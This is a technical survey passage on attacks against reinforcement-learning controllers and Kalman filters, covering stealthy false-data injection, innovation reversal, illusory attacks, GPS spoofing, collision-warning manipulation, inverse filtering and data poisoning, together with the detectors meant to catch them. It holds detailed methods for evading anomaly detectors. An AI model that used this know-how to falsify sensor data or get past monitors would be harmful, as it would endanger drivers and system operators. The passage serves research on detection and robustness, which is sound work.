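This resembles a gate followed by a prediction, but it differs from Bayesian filtering in three ways. First, a Kalman filter predicts a measurement before it arrives, whereas the detector's input includes the reading it tries to rebuild, so a false reading can influence its own test. Second, the networks receive no actions, so they learn which sequences the existing policy normally produces, not how each action changes the state. A new policy would therefore need new recordings. Third, although the code inside each network is random, the output is a single repaired reading that the policy treats as certain.

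The defence raised the score in every test against attackers that did not know about it. For a PPO policy on HalfCheetah, a learned attacker reduced the score to 833, and the defence raised it to 3,765. For a PPO policy on Ant, an attack on action values reduced the score to −157, and the defence raised it to only 1,042. Without an attack, the defended policies kept at least 91 per cent of their reward, partly because the detector classified at least 95 per cent of ordinary readings correctly.

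Xiong and colleagues report a higher worst score than ATLA in five of ten comparisons. Four of those five wins came from policies trained with the TD3 algorithm, whereas ATLA used PPO. When both methods used PPO, ATLA had the higher worst score on four of five tasks.

Xiong and colleagues also tested attacks that targeted the policy, detector and denoiser together. The largest loss was 28 per cent of the defended reward, for a TD3 policy on Ant, but the reward rose in 23 of the 40 tests. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the original attack, so a higher reward means the search for a better attack failed. They attribute these failures to the defence's randomness and the difficulty of fooling the policy and detector at once, but a more thorough search might still succeed.

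### Several policies instead of one

Training against the strongest attacker can make a policy needlessly cautious when attacks are weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) tries to avoid this with Protected, the method that overtook A3B after adapting to the attacker. Protected keeps several non-dominated policies.

Suppose policy A scores 100 without an attack and 10 under the strongest one, B scores 70 and 60, and C scores 60 and 50. B does better than C in both cases, so C is dominated and can be discarded. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A designer who considered only the worst case would keep only B, which scores 30 points less than A when nobody attacks. Protected keeps both A and B, so it can shift between them after deployment.

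The controller learns from the total reward of each episode, so it doesn't need to estimate the true state or identify the attacker. Learning takes many episodes when rewards are noisy. If total reward has a standard deviation of about 1,000 points across episodes and two policies differ by 500 on average, each policy needs roughly 32 episodes before the difference is twice its standard error. Five policies would need about 160 episodes.

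Needing so many trials strengthens the earlier objection to using the method in a vehicle. The attacker can also change tactics. If it stops attacking for a while, the controller shifts towards A, and the next strong attack leaves the controller with 10 points instead of 60. The method therefore works best against an attacker who changes slowly.

### The contest as a game

The controller and attacker can also be treated as players with opposite goals. The attacker sees the true state and the controller sees only the readings, so game theorists call this a one-sided partially observable stochastic game.

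The three-state ring from the first section is small enough to analyse by hand. The controller earns a point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and tossing a coin at every step guaranteed 50 points. Memory can't reveal the starting state, but it lets the controller pick a plan at random once and stick to it:

| Plan | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
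| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move once, then stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Move twice, then stay | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Pick one of these plans at random | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

These plans ignore the readings, so no attacker can lower the values. If the attacker also chooses the starting state and the controller can't see its rewards, the attacker can make all three states equally likely and always show "state 1". Staying then earns an average of 2/3 of a point per step and moving earns 1/3, so no strategy can average more than 66.7 points. The random choice of plan is therefore within 0.4 points of the best possible guarantee.

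At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The controller's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average reward against every attacker in the model, even one who knows the strategy but not the controller's random choices. It may earn no more than that minimum against a weak attacker. With unmanipulated readings, the random choice of plan still earns 66.3 on the ring, while the best ordinary policy earns 100.

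A belief remains useful in such a game. For any fixed plan, an attacker who knows the state can choose the best response to each state separately, so the plan's guarantee is the average of its worst-case results in each state, weighted by the belief. If state 1 has probability 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, moving once and then staying guarantees 89.9, while always staying guarantees 20. But updating the belief requires knowing the attacker's rule. The controller can assume the equilibrium rule, but the belief will be wrong if the attacker departs from it. The original equilibrium strategy still keeps its guarantee, but a controller that makes a new plan from the wrong belief can lose that guarantee.

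Finding an equilibrium is much harder for larger problems. If a sensor has ten possible outputs and the controller can brake or continue, there are 1,110 possible histories of one, two or three readings. A deterministic policy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so there are 2¹¹¹⁰ possible policies. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the controller commits to a policy and the attacker responds. The paper proves that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to find when the attacker can falsify observations, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the attacker cannot falsify observations, the best defence that uses only the current state can be computed efficiently.

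A robust POMDP is a related model in which the designer knows only that T or Z lies in some set and prepares for the worst member. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack setting as a version in which Z varies, and contrast it with earlier robust POMDPs in which the designer prepares for the worst transitions. If an attacker adds 0, 3 or 6 m to every reading and never changes the offset, a filter can keep one belief for each offset. If the offset can change at every reading, there are 59,049 possible sequences of offsets after ten readings. The controller can instead record only which states are still possible, as the pessimistic controller does, but then it loses the probabilities of those states.

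### A learned opponent can be too weak

The game is simpler if the opponent acts only once. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) studies an opponent who chooses the hidden starting state and never alters the readings. Ahuja proves that, in a finite game, the best average result the controller can guarantee by randomising over policies equals the lowest average the opponent can hold it to by randomising over starting states.

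The test game was Battleship, where the controller fires at hidden ships and the opponent chooses their positions. A controller trained only on uniformly random layouts averaged 90.0 shots on those layouts and 100.3 when the ships were spread out. With training on a mixture of layouts, the averages were 91.3 and 94.5, which reduced the gap from 10.3 shots to 3.1. The 100.3 can't be quite right, because the paper gives 100.0 as the average of the worst tenth of the same games. The true gap was probably closer to 10, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

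Ahuja then alternated between training the opponent and the controller. A fully trained opponent can't do worse than choosing layouts uniformly at random, because that option is always available. Yet in four of nine rounds, the learned layouts were easier for the current controller than random ones. Training one opponent for four times as long changed its first-round result from 1.42 shots easier than random to 0.10 shots harder. These differences are too small to be conclusive. On a 100-cell board, Ahuja's statistical bound requires a difference of about 36 shots to establish with 95 per cent confidence which layouts were harder.

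The same check applies to ATLA. A policy that scores well against its training attacker may have learned a good defence, or the attacker may have been too weak.

Ahuja's Battleship controller is a network without an explicit belief or recurrent memory, although the board it sees records earlier hits and misses. The best scripted players remained substantially better than the trained networks, and Ahuja attributes the strength of such players to their approximating the belief over possible layouts. Battleship suits an explicit belief particularly well because its rules are known and every reported hit or miss is true.

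## How can an attacker move a filter's estimate without raising an alarm?

A gate limits how far one false measurement can move a Kalman filter's estimate, but an attacker who knows the gate's threshold can still send a long series of measurements that all pass. Control engineers call such attacks stealthy false-data injection. They usually let the attacker change a reading by any amount, provided that the detector's alarm rate stays at or near its normal level, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually limit the distance between the true reading and the false one, as most of the experiments described so far did.

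### A drift inside the gate

In the earlier scalar example, the gain is 0.5, the innovation variance is 2, and a 99 per cent gate accepts innovations up to 3.64. If the attacker picks every reading so that the innovation is exactly 3.64, each reading raises the estimate by 1.82, and ten raise it by about 18. The true state typically moves only about 2 in that time.

The attacker has to increase the offset added to the readings, because each reading must exceed an estimate that the attack has already raised. The first reading is about 4 too high and the tenth about 20. If a budget limited each offset to ε, the attack could never shift this filter's estimate by more than ε, because the shift is a weighted average of the offsets.

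Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, call this a zero-alarm attack. Their equations show why it works. Let e be the true state minus the filter's prediction. In normal operation,

e′ = F(I − KH)e − FKv + w,

where the term −FKHe corrects part of the previous error. An attacker who sets the innovation to a chosen value z̃ changes this to

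e′ = Fe − FKz̃ + w.

The correction has disappeared, so the measurements no longer pull the estimate back towards the truth.

A defender can detect a zero-alarm attack by noticing that the usual false alarms have stopped. A 99 per cent gate that checks ten readings a second should raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, and the probability of a full minute without one is 0.2 per cent. Hashemi and colleagues therefore define a second type, the hidden attack, which raises alarms at exactly the normal rate. The definition doesn't limit the innovations in the 1 per cent of steps that raise an alarm, so the attacker can make those as large as they like. These innovations affect the estimate only if the filter reports the alarm but still uses the measurement.

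For both attacks, the attacker must know the model, the filter and the control inputs, and be able to read and replace every sensor's measurements at every step. Hashemi and colleagues compare assuming such an attacker to designing a building for a 1,000-year earthquake.

### Tests that add up evidence

The ten-step windowed test easily catches the drift, because ten innovations of 3.64 give a total of 66 against a threshold of 23.2. The test would usually raise the alarm by the third false reading. The attacker can respond by holding the innovation just below 2.15, which keeps the total under the threshold and still moves the estimate by almost 11 in ten steps. Gupta and colleagues cite this weakness to constant innovations as one reason to develop better detectors.

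A longer window helps only up to a point. The test adds up squared innovations, and the square of 1.41 equals the average square of genuine innovations. An attacker who holds the innovation at 1.41 can therefore move the estimate by 0.71 at every step, and the total will look normal over a window of any length.

Genuine innovations average zero, so a test that keeps their signs can do better. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. To detect a shift in the average innovation from 0 to 1 in this example, the test adds the log-likelihood ratio, (z − 0.5)/2, for each innovation z. A second sum detects shifts in the other direction. With an alarm threshold of 5, each sum raises a false alarm at most once every 148 steps on average.

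The table shows the furthest an attacker can push the estimate without raising an alarm, if the attacker controls every innovation and the cumulative sum starts at zero.

| Test | In 10 steps | In 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, 99% | 18 | 182 |
| Ten-step window, 99% | 11 | 108 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | 7.5 | 30 |

The cumulative sum test slows the drift considerably but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can hold the innovation at 0.5 without adding anything to the sum. A designer can tune the test to detect smaller changes, but it then takes longer to detect large ones.

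Quickest detection balances delay against false alarms. In the Bayesian version studied by Gupta and colleagues, an attack begins with a fixed small probability at each step, and the detector tracks the probability that it has already begun. They prove that raising the alarm when this probability passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given limit on false alarms. Suppose an attack begins with probability 0.01 at each step, and each of the next five readings is five times as likely under attack as in normal operation. The tracked probability rises to 0.05, 0.23, 0.61, 0.89 and 0.98, so a threshold of 0.95 raises the alarm at the fifth reading.

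This is a Bayesian filter that treats "under attack" as a persistent hidden state, as in the attack model suggested earlier for the exact filter. The calculation is harder here because, once the attack begins, each innovation depends on the earlier false ones and on when the attack started. The optimal threshold also changes over time, so Gupta and colleagues propose QUICKDET, a simpler detector with a constant threshold. For an attacker who picks the worst moment to begin, they adapt a generalised cumulative-sum test.

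The paper reports that its detectors clearly outperform earlier ones in simulation. But the Bayesian detector works only if the form of the attack, or at least a list of possible forms, is known, and the method assumes that the attacker cannot reach some of the sensors.

### Reversing the innovation

Those safe sensors matter because one attack leaves the innovation statistics unchanged. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018), in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, describe a family of attacks from earlier work that replace the innovation z with Tz + b, where T is a matrix and b is random noise. If the attacker picks T and b so that Tz + b has the same covariance as z, the chi-squared test raises alarms at its usual rate. The estimation error is largest when T = −I and b = 0, which reverses the sign of each innovation.

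The growth of the error is easy to derive in the scalar example. Let m be the estimate of a filter that receives the genuine measurements, and m̃ the estimate of the attacked filter. At each step,

m′ = m + 0.5z and m̃′ = m̃ − 0.5z.

The difference m̃ − m therefore changes by −z. Genuine innovations are independent and have variance 2, so after n steps the difference has variance 2n. The genuine filter's own prediction error has variance 1 and is independent of the earlier innovations, since otherwise the filter could have used them to predict better. The variances add up, so the attacked filter's prediction error has variance

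1 + 2n.

After ten steps this is 21, and the typical error has grown from 1 to 4.6. The filter still reports a variance of 1.

The attacker can reverse the sign of the innovation, which makes the filter correct its estimate in the wrong direction. For example, if a correct filter would lower its estimate of the gap to the car ahead by 5 m, the attacked filter raises it by 5 m. Reversing the sign of a zero-mean Gaussian innovation doesn't change its distribution, so the gate, the window and the cumulative sum all keep their normal false alarm rates.

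If the attacker instead sent random innovations with the right variance, independent of the true state, the error variance would grow only as 1 + n. Reversal does more damage because it uses the information in the genuine innovations to push the estimate away from the true state. It still does less damage than the drift, which moves the estimate by 18 in ten steps, and it doesn't let the attacker choose the direction of the error.

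The attacker must read every genuine measurement, run an accurate copy of the unattacked filter, and replace every measurement the real filter receives. The copy is essential because if the attacker reversed each innovation relative to the attacked filter's own prediction, the errors would compound, and after three steps the innovation variance would be about 19 instead of 2.

A sensor outside the attacker's control also exposes the reversal. Suppose the designer has a second sensor of the same accuracy and uses it only to check the filter. After ten steps of the attack, the difference between this sensor's reading and the filter's prediction has variance 22 instead of 2. A 99 per cent gate on that difference would raise an alarm 44 per cent of the time.

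Chattopadhyay and Mitra try to get a similar benefit without knowing which sensors are safe, assuming only that the attacker controls at most a certain number at once. Their filter compares the estimates from different groups of sensors and learns a gain that keeps the disagreements small, while limiting the error when there is no attack. They also use the disagreements to detect attacks. A simplified version of the filter reduced the mean squared error by up to half compared with a method given the list of safe sensors, and the detector raised the probability of detection by up to 75 per cent. The convergence proof covers attackers whose rule for generating errors doesn't change over time.

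### When the error has no limit

*Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) describes an attacker who aims to make the estimation error grow to infinity while keeping the change in the innovations small. Whether the attacker can do this depends largely on the state-transition matrix F, which determines how an error evolves once the measurements no longer correct it.

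The next table gives the zero-alarm drift for three values of F. The noise variances are unchanged, and the gain and gate are recalculated for each value.

| F | Shift after 10 readings | After 50 readings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 91 | None |
| 1.1 | 32.1 | About 2,350 | None |

With F = 1.1, the system amplifies old errors and the drift grows exponentially. With F = 0.9, any displacement shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the drift levels off. Hashemi and colleagues calculate similar limits for systems with several components, as ellipsoids that contain every state an attack can reach.

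Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out the condition for unbounded error in linear systems with a Kalman filter. Suppose F has an eigenvector q with eigenvalue λ, so Fq = λq, and |λ| > 1. An attacker can add to each reading the change that displacing the state by cλᵗq would cause, where c is a small number and t counts the steps. This false displacement grows exactly as a real one would, so the innovations stay almost normal. The attacker needs to control only the sensors that would respond to a displacement along q. According to *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023), a designer can find the smallest such set by counting the non-zero entries of Hq for each unstable eigenvector.

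Systems with eigenvalues of size exactly 1 are marginal, and Hashemi and colleagues note that their error may or may not grow without limit. The scalar random walk is marginal, and its error grows because the attacker keeps pushing the estimate. A vehicle with a position and a roughly constant speed is also marginal, but more dangerous because a constant error in speed produces a growing error in position. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) includes this kind of growth in its analysis. If an attacker who controls the position sensor makes its readings drift by an extra 0.1 metres per second, the filter's speed estimate soon includes that drift and its innovations return to normal. After a minute, the estimated position is wrong by 6 metres, the same offset that caused the crash in the road example.

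*Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which an estimator is insecure in a network of sensors that share their estimates. It proves that if any of these conditions fails, a strictly stealthy attack can cause only a bounded error. A designer can therefore gain protection by choosing what each sensor measures. One condition concerns the eigenvectors of the state-transition matrix F, and it always holds when F is the identity matrix, as in a random walk.

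These results are for linear systems, but part of the theory also applies to learned controllers if the dynamics and sensors are linear. The equation for e′ contains no action, because the filter's prediction already includes the action the controller took. The drift, the reversal and the growth of the error are therefore the same whether a neural network or a simple formula chooses the actions.

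Hashemi and colleagues calculate which states of the vehicle an attack can reach by assuming that the action is a fixed matrix times the estimate, so a small error in the estimate causes a small error in the action. Their limits don't cover a learned policy that may switch from continuing to braking when the estimate changes by a few centimetres. The SHIFT-I attack on image-based policies, described earlier, also aims to avoid detection, by keeping each false frame consistent with the previous false ones. Its evidence is experimental and includes no theorem about when the damage is bounded.

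### Delayed collision warnings

Yuzhe Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, tested how a manipulated estimate affects a driver. In their simulation, a Kalman filter combines camera and radar measurements of the car ahead 20 times a second. A fixed rule then sets the warning light to green if the gap isn't closing, yellow if it is closing at a safe distance, and red if the driver must brake. The modelled driver reacts after 1.2 seconds. The attacker knows the filter's parameters and can alter the camera's measurements but not the radar's.

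In the first scenario, the vehicle closes on a slower car at 10 m/s. Without an attack, the driver starts braking with 14.6 m left and needs 12.8 m to avoid a crash. The attacker tries to replace the first ten red lights with green ones, which would delay braking by half a second. The driver would then start braking with 9.6 m left and crash.

In the second scenario, the car ahead is pulling away and another car is 7 m behind the driver's vehicle. The attacker tries to show a red light for 40 steps (2 seconds) so that the driver brakes for no reason and the car behind hits the vehicle.

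| Scenario | Wrong steps without planning | Wrong steps with 1.25 seconds of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the red light | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Show a false red light | 3 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

A step is wrong when the light differs from what the attacker wanted. With 25 steps (1.25 seconds) of manipulation before the target period, the attack led to a collision in both scenarios. Ma and colleagues conclude that the attack fails without this preparation. This is clearly true in the second scenario, where three wrong steps shorten the braking to 1.85 seconds and the car behind closes by 6.7 m, less than the 7 m needed for a crash.

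The first scenario is less convincing because the driver would probably have braked too late even without the planning. One wrong light lasts 0.05 seconds, and Ma and colleagues assume that a light must last 1.2 seconds before the driver responds.

Planning also made the attack harder for the driver to notice. In the first scenario, a simpler attacker who always changed the measurements as much as possible altered the light in 23 of the 25 preparatory steps. The planned attack did not alter the light in any of these steps, and the sum of its squared changes to the measurements was about 30 times smaller. In the second scenario, the planned attack turned some green lights yellow, but many production vehicles show only the red warning, so their drivers would not see this change.

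"Stealthy" here means that the driver sees the usual lights before the target period. The experiments included no test on the innovations, and such a test might well have caught the attack. In the first scenario, the attacker produced no green lights when able to change each component by at most 14 (metres or metres per second), four with a limit of 16, and all ten only with a limit of 18. The attack mainly changed the speed, so the camera probably disagreed with the correct radar by up to 18 m/s. Ma and colleagues only required the false values to stay within a physically plausible range (−30 to 30 m/s for speed).

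They also recorded the simulated drives in advance and calculated the collisions from the driver's delay, so the vehicle never responded to the false warnings. A neural network located the cars in the camera images, but a fixed rule controlled the lights. The experiment doesn't show how a learned driving policy would respond.

### When a filter rejects the honest sensor

Self-driving cars also combine sensors to work out their own position, and *Drift with Devil* (2020) examines how secure this is when an attacker falsifies the GPS signal. A small calculation shows how a gate can undermine the protection that the other sensors should provide against a false GPS position.

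Suppose GPS has a typical error of 1 m and a second position sensor has one of 5 m. The position follows the earlier random walk, and the filter has a separate 99 per cent gate for each sensor. An attacker holds the GPS innovation at the edge of its gate. If the filter used every measurement, the second sensor would stop the drift only once the error reached about 91 m. With two equally accurate sensors, the drift would stop at 3.5 m.

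With the gates in place, the estimate's error may never stop growing. After eight false GPS readings, the estimate is off by 13.2 m, which puts the second sensor's typical innovation outside its 13.1 m gate. The filter starts to reject the second sensor, which is accurate, and relies increasingly on the false GPS. The rejections raise alarms, so the attack is no longer stealthy, but the alarms identify the wrong sensor as faulty.

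### Inferring a belief from actions

A stealthy attacker needs to know the filter's estimate to choose the next innovation. *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?* (Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy, 2019) shows how an observer can use inverse filtering to infer that estimate from the controller's behaviour. In the paper's main example, a radar tracks a drone, updates its belief about the drone's position, and acts on that belief. The drone uses its own position and the radar's actions to calculate a probability distribution over the radar's possible beliefs.

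For a Kalman filter, the problem has a neat solution. A drone that knows the model can calculate the radar's covariance in advance and needs to infer only the mean. In the scalar example, the mean changes by

m′ = 0.5m + 0.5(s′ + v′),

where s′ is the drone's new position and v′ is the radar's measurement noise. The drone knows s′ but not v′. This is a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which m is the hidden state and the radar's actions are the measurements, so the drone can run a Kalman filter of its own to estimate m.

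The drone can estimate m fairly well even without watching the radar, because the drone's own position largely determines the radar's estimate. The drone's uncertainty about m then settles at a standard deviation of 0.58. If it does watch, and each action reveals m with a typical error of 0.5, the uncertainty falls to 0.36. An attacker who writes all the filter's readings has less need for this technique, because no measurement noise is hidden from them and their initial uncertainty about m halves at every step.

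Other filters are harder to invert. If the radar has a finite number of possible readings, each reading leads to a different belief, so the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially. With ten possible readings, there are a million possible beliefs after six steps. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy therefore also offer a particle filter, in which each particle is one possible history of the radar's readings and beliefs. They also show how to estimate the accuracy of the radar's sensor, and how the drone can move to reveal that accuracy faster.

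Their method assumes that the drone knows how the radar turns beliefs into actions, and that the radar doesn't know it is being probed. The general formula allows any known rule, so in principle it covers a learned policy if the observer has its network, but the Kalman version requires the action to be proportional to the estimate. An observer would also learn much less from a policy with only two actions. For example, with the earlier crash penalty, if a vehicle keeps its speed, the observer learns only that the vehicle's estimated probability of needing to brake is below about 1 per cent.

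*Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-Adversarial Systems* (Singh, 2025) extends inverse filtering to nonlinear systems and to cases where the observer must learn the model. The thesis proves that, under mild conditions, its inverse particle filter's estimates converge to those of the best possible inverse filter. Its experiments suggest that a more advanced inverse filter can improve the result even when the observer is wrong about which filter the other side uses.

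### Steering a belief with genuine data

An attacker can also mislead Bayesian inference without inventing any data. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who may only delete or repeat true observations. Each observation Xᵢ gets a whole-number weight wᵢ, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone and 2 includes it twice. For an unknown quantity θ, the updated belief becomes

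b(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · Πᵢ P(Xᵢ|θ)^wᵢ.

The attacker picks a target belief and looks for the weights that bring the filter's belief closest to it within a fixed number of changes. Every observation is real, so checking observations individually will not find a false one.

An attacker can noticeably shift an estimate just by deleting some readings and repeating others. Suppose someone estimates a constant by averaging ten readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker deletes the two lowest readings and repeats the two highest, the average rises by about 0.5, or 1.6 times its standard error.

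Even in a larger dataset, a few changes can reverse the sign of an estimate. Carreau and colleagues tested this on a trial that offered microcredit to a random selection of 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original estimate of the effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95 per cent interval that just included zero. After 20 deletions or repetitions, equal to 0.12 per cent of the data, the estimate was 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion about expanding the programme. The case favoured the attacker because the original effect was uncertain and the model assumed Gaussian noise, which gives extreme profits a large influence.

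The attack can also shift one estimate while leaving another almost unchanged. In a model of Boston house prices, changing about 7 per cent of the records reduced the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 but barely changed that of a house's age. The attack chose similar records under two different priors, so an attacker may not need to know the prior when there is plenty of data. Removing duplicates is only a partial defence, because real datasets contain genuine duplicates and the attack can work by deleting records alone.

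*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes attacks that target a few averages, or a decision directly, so the attacker doesn't have to specify a complete target belief. A Bayesian decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, so the attacker only has to make one action's expected utility higher than every other's. For the vehicle with a crash penalty of 100, the attacker only has to lower the probability that it must brake from just above 1 per cent to just below it. The paper reports that deleting a handful of observations can reverse a decision, although moving a regression coefficient from about 2 to 0 in one simulation took 100 changes to 200 observations.

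Both papers study inference from a complete dataset, which the attacker sees before choosing what to change. Someone attacking a running filter would have to decide whether to drop or repeat each reading before seeing the later ones. If the filter should receive ten readings a second, it could also detect a missing reading or an old timestamp, so the attack would be harder to hide than in a table of 16,560 businesses.

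## Which attacks can no filter detect, and what helps besides filtering?

Each stealthy attack described so far gets past particular tests, but another test might catch it. If the false readings have exactly the same probability distribution as genuine ones, however, no test on the readings can detect the attack, and the controller needs information from another source.

### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

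A detector classifies a history of readings and actions as normal operation or an attack. Let P be the probability of each history in normal operation and P′ its probability under the attack. Comparing the ratio P′/P with a threshold detects the attack at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

The KL divergence between P and P′ limits how good even this test can be. If the false-alarm rate is p and the detection rate is d, then

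p ln(p/d) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−d)) ≤ KL(P‖P′).

With a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, the detection rate can be at most 6 per cent when the divergence is 0.01, 17 per cent when it is 0.1 and 69 per cent when it is 1. When the divergence is zero, the detection rate must equal the false-alarm rate, so the detector does no better than raising alarms at random. This holds for a Kalman filter's gate, a neural network and a human observer, because all of them work from the same history.

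### Attacks that look exactly like normal operation

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks designed around this limit. An ε-illusory attack reduces the controller's reward as much as possible while keeping KL(P‖P′) at or below ε. This ε limits how detectable the attack is, whereas the attack budget ε limits the distance between true and false readings. A perfect illusory attack changes the readings but keeps KL(P‖P′) at zero.

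To build a perfect attack, the attacker simulates a false sequence of states. The first false state comes from the same distribution as real starting states. After each action, the attacker draws the next false state from the transition distribution T, using the previous false state and the action the controller took. The controller then sees a world that behaves exactly as its model predicts, while the real vehicle goes somewhere else.

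For example, suppose the vehicle's sensor is exact and first detects the obstacle at a random distance, uniform between 50 and 150 m. If an attacker adds 6 m to every reading, successive readings still fall as T predicts, but 6 per cent of first readings exceed 150 m, which never happens without an attack. The attacker can avoid this by subtracting 94 m from every reading instead whenever the starting distance is above 144 m. A true distance of 147 m then appears as 53 m, and the first readings are again uniform between 50 and 150 m. The policy that brakes at a reading of 30 m crashes in 94 per cent of approaches. In the rest it stops far too early, which the attacker must accept to remain undetectable.

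Such an attacker must know T, see the controller's actions and be able to replace every reading. The attack also requires that the controller have no other evidence, such as its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller works out its reward from the readings, so the attacker can falsify the reward too.

### Failing to detect and failing to act well

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step problem to show how staying undetected weakens an attack. The true state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. The controller reads the state and picks one of two actions. Its average reward is 1 without an attack, 0 if an attacker always shows the wrong state, and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack. If a wrong action gives no reward, these figures imply that the right action gives a reward of 2 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2.

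The illusory attacker always shows "2" in state 1 and shows "1" half the time in state 2. The reading "1" then appears with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. A controller that trusts the sensor is right only in half of the state-2 cases, so it earns 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

A controller that knew the attacker's rule could do much better. After the reading "1", it would know that the state is 2 and earn 1/2. After the reading "2", both states are equally likely, and acting for state 1 earns 1 on average. Its overall average would be 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. A controller that ignores the sensor and always acts for state 1 earns 2/3 on average, whatever the attacker does.

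| Attacker's rule | Chance of reading "1" | Trusts the sensor | Knows the rule | Ignores the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always show the wrong state | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Show "1" a third of the time, whatever the state | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A controller can therefore fail to detect an attack and still act well under it. The illusory attack is undetectable, yet a controller that expected it would lose only a sixth of its reward. Compared with the illusory attack, the attack in the last row does less harm to a controller that trusts its readings but more to one that knows about the attack, because the readings carry no information.

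The controller cannot use Bayes' rule to work out which row it is in. Suppose it assigns probability ρ to the illusory attack and 1 − ρ to no attack. Each reading is equally likely in both cases, so ρ never changes, however many episodes the controller sees, and the designer has to supply its value. The controller should trust the sensor if ρ is below 0.4, ignore it if ρ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act on the attacker's rule if ρ is higher.

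An attacker who accepts some risk of detection can do more damage. If the attacker shows the wrong state three-quarters of the time in state 2, the trusting controller earns only 1/12, and the divergence is 0.057. With 3 per cent false alarms, no test could detect this from a single episode more than about 12 per cent of the time. The divergences of independent episodes add up, so the limit rises to 73 per cent after 20 episodes.

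Knowing the attacker's rule helps less in longer problems. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that if the attacker remembers the whole history, the hidden state of the controller's POMDP keeps growing, so finding the best response can be intractable even when the controller knows exactly how the attacker behaves.

### Tests on simulated tasks and on people

The main experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright, and controlling Hopper and HalfCheetah. The detector, which Tom Haider and colleagues published in 2023, learns from normal runs how readings change over time and scores how unusual each new reading is. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a cumulative-sum test that raises a false alarm in about 3 per cent of episodes.

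Their perfect attack reflects the starting state through the centre of the starting distribution, which is symmetric in all four tasks, and then simulates the false world from the reflected state. They also trained a second attacker by reinforcement learning. Its reward includes a penalty for the squared distance between each false reading and the one that T predicts from the previous false reading. They used this penalty in place of the KL divergence, which is very hard to estimate for whole histories, so the results don't establish a value of ε for the trained attacks.

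The table gives the controller's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes that raised an alarm. The earlier attack is the learned one from Zhang and colleagues. The two learned attacks had a budget of 0.2 per step on rescaled readings, while the perfect attack had a budget of 1.

| Task | No attack | Earlier learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
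| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Staying hidden weakened the attack very little in CartPole but considerably in HalfCheetah and Hopper. The perfect attack raised alarms at the normal rate, as the theory requires. The learned attack raised none in HalfCheetah, where about 31 false alarms would be normal in the 1,000 test episodes. The absence of alarms is evidence of an attack, as with the zero-alarm attack on a Kalman filter. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the learned attack's strength to this detector's sensitivity in each task, so a different detector might catch it more often.

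The combined score for damage and detection counts every detected attack as harmless. This favours the defence, because a pole can fall within a second and the reported rates don't show whether the alarm came before or after the damage.

Making the policy more robust helped less as the falsifications grew. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the readings so that small changes matter less, improved performance under attack by an average of 61 per cent when the attack budget was 0.05, but by only 15 per cent when it was 0.2. For ATLA, the improvements were 10 and 8 per cent.

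In a study by Franzmeyer and colleagues, graduate students watched short videos of CartPole and the pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They rejected 34 per cent of the genuine videos, 32 per cent of those with a learned illusory attack and 81 per cent of those with the earlier learned attack. The paper reports ten participants, although the percentages fit nine sets of answers. With so few answers, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points between genuine and illusory videos. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long, so people had little chance to notice anything odd.

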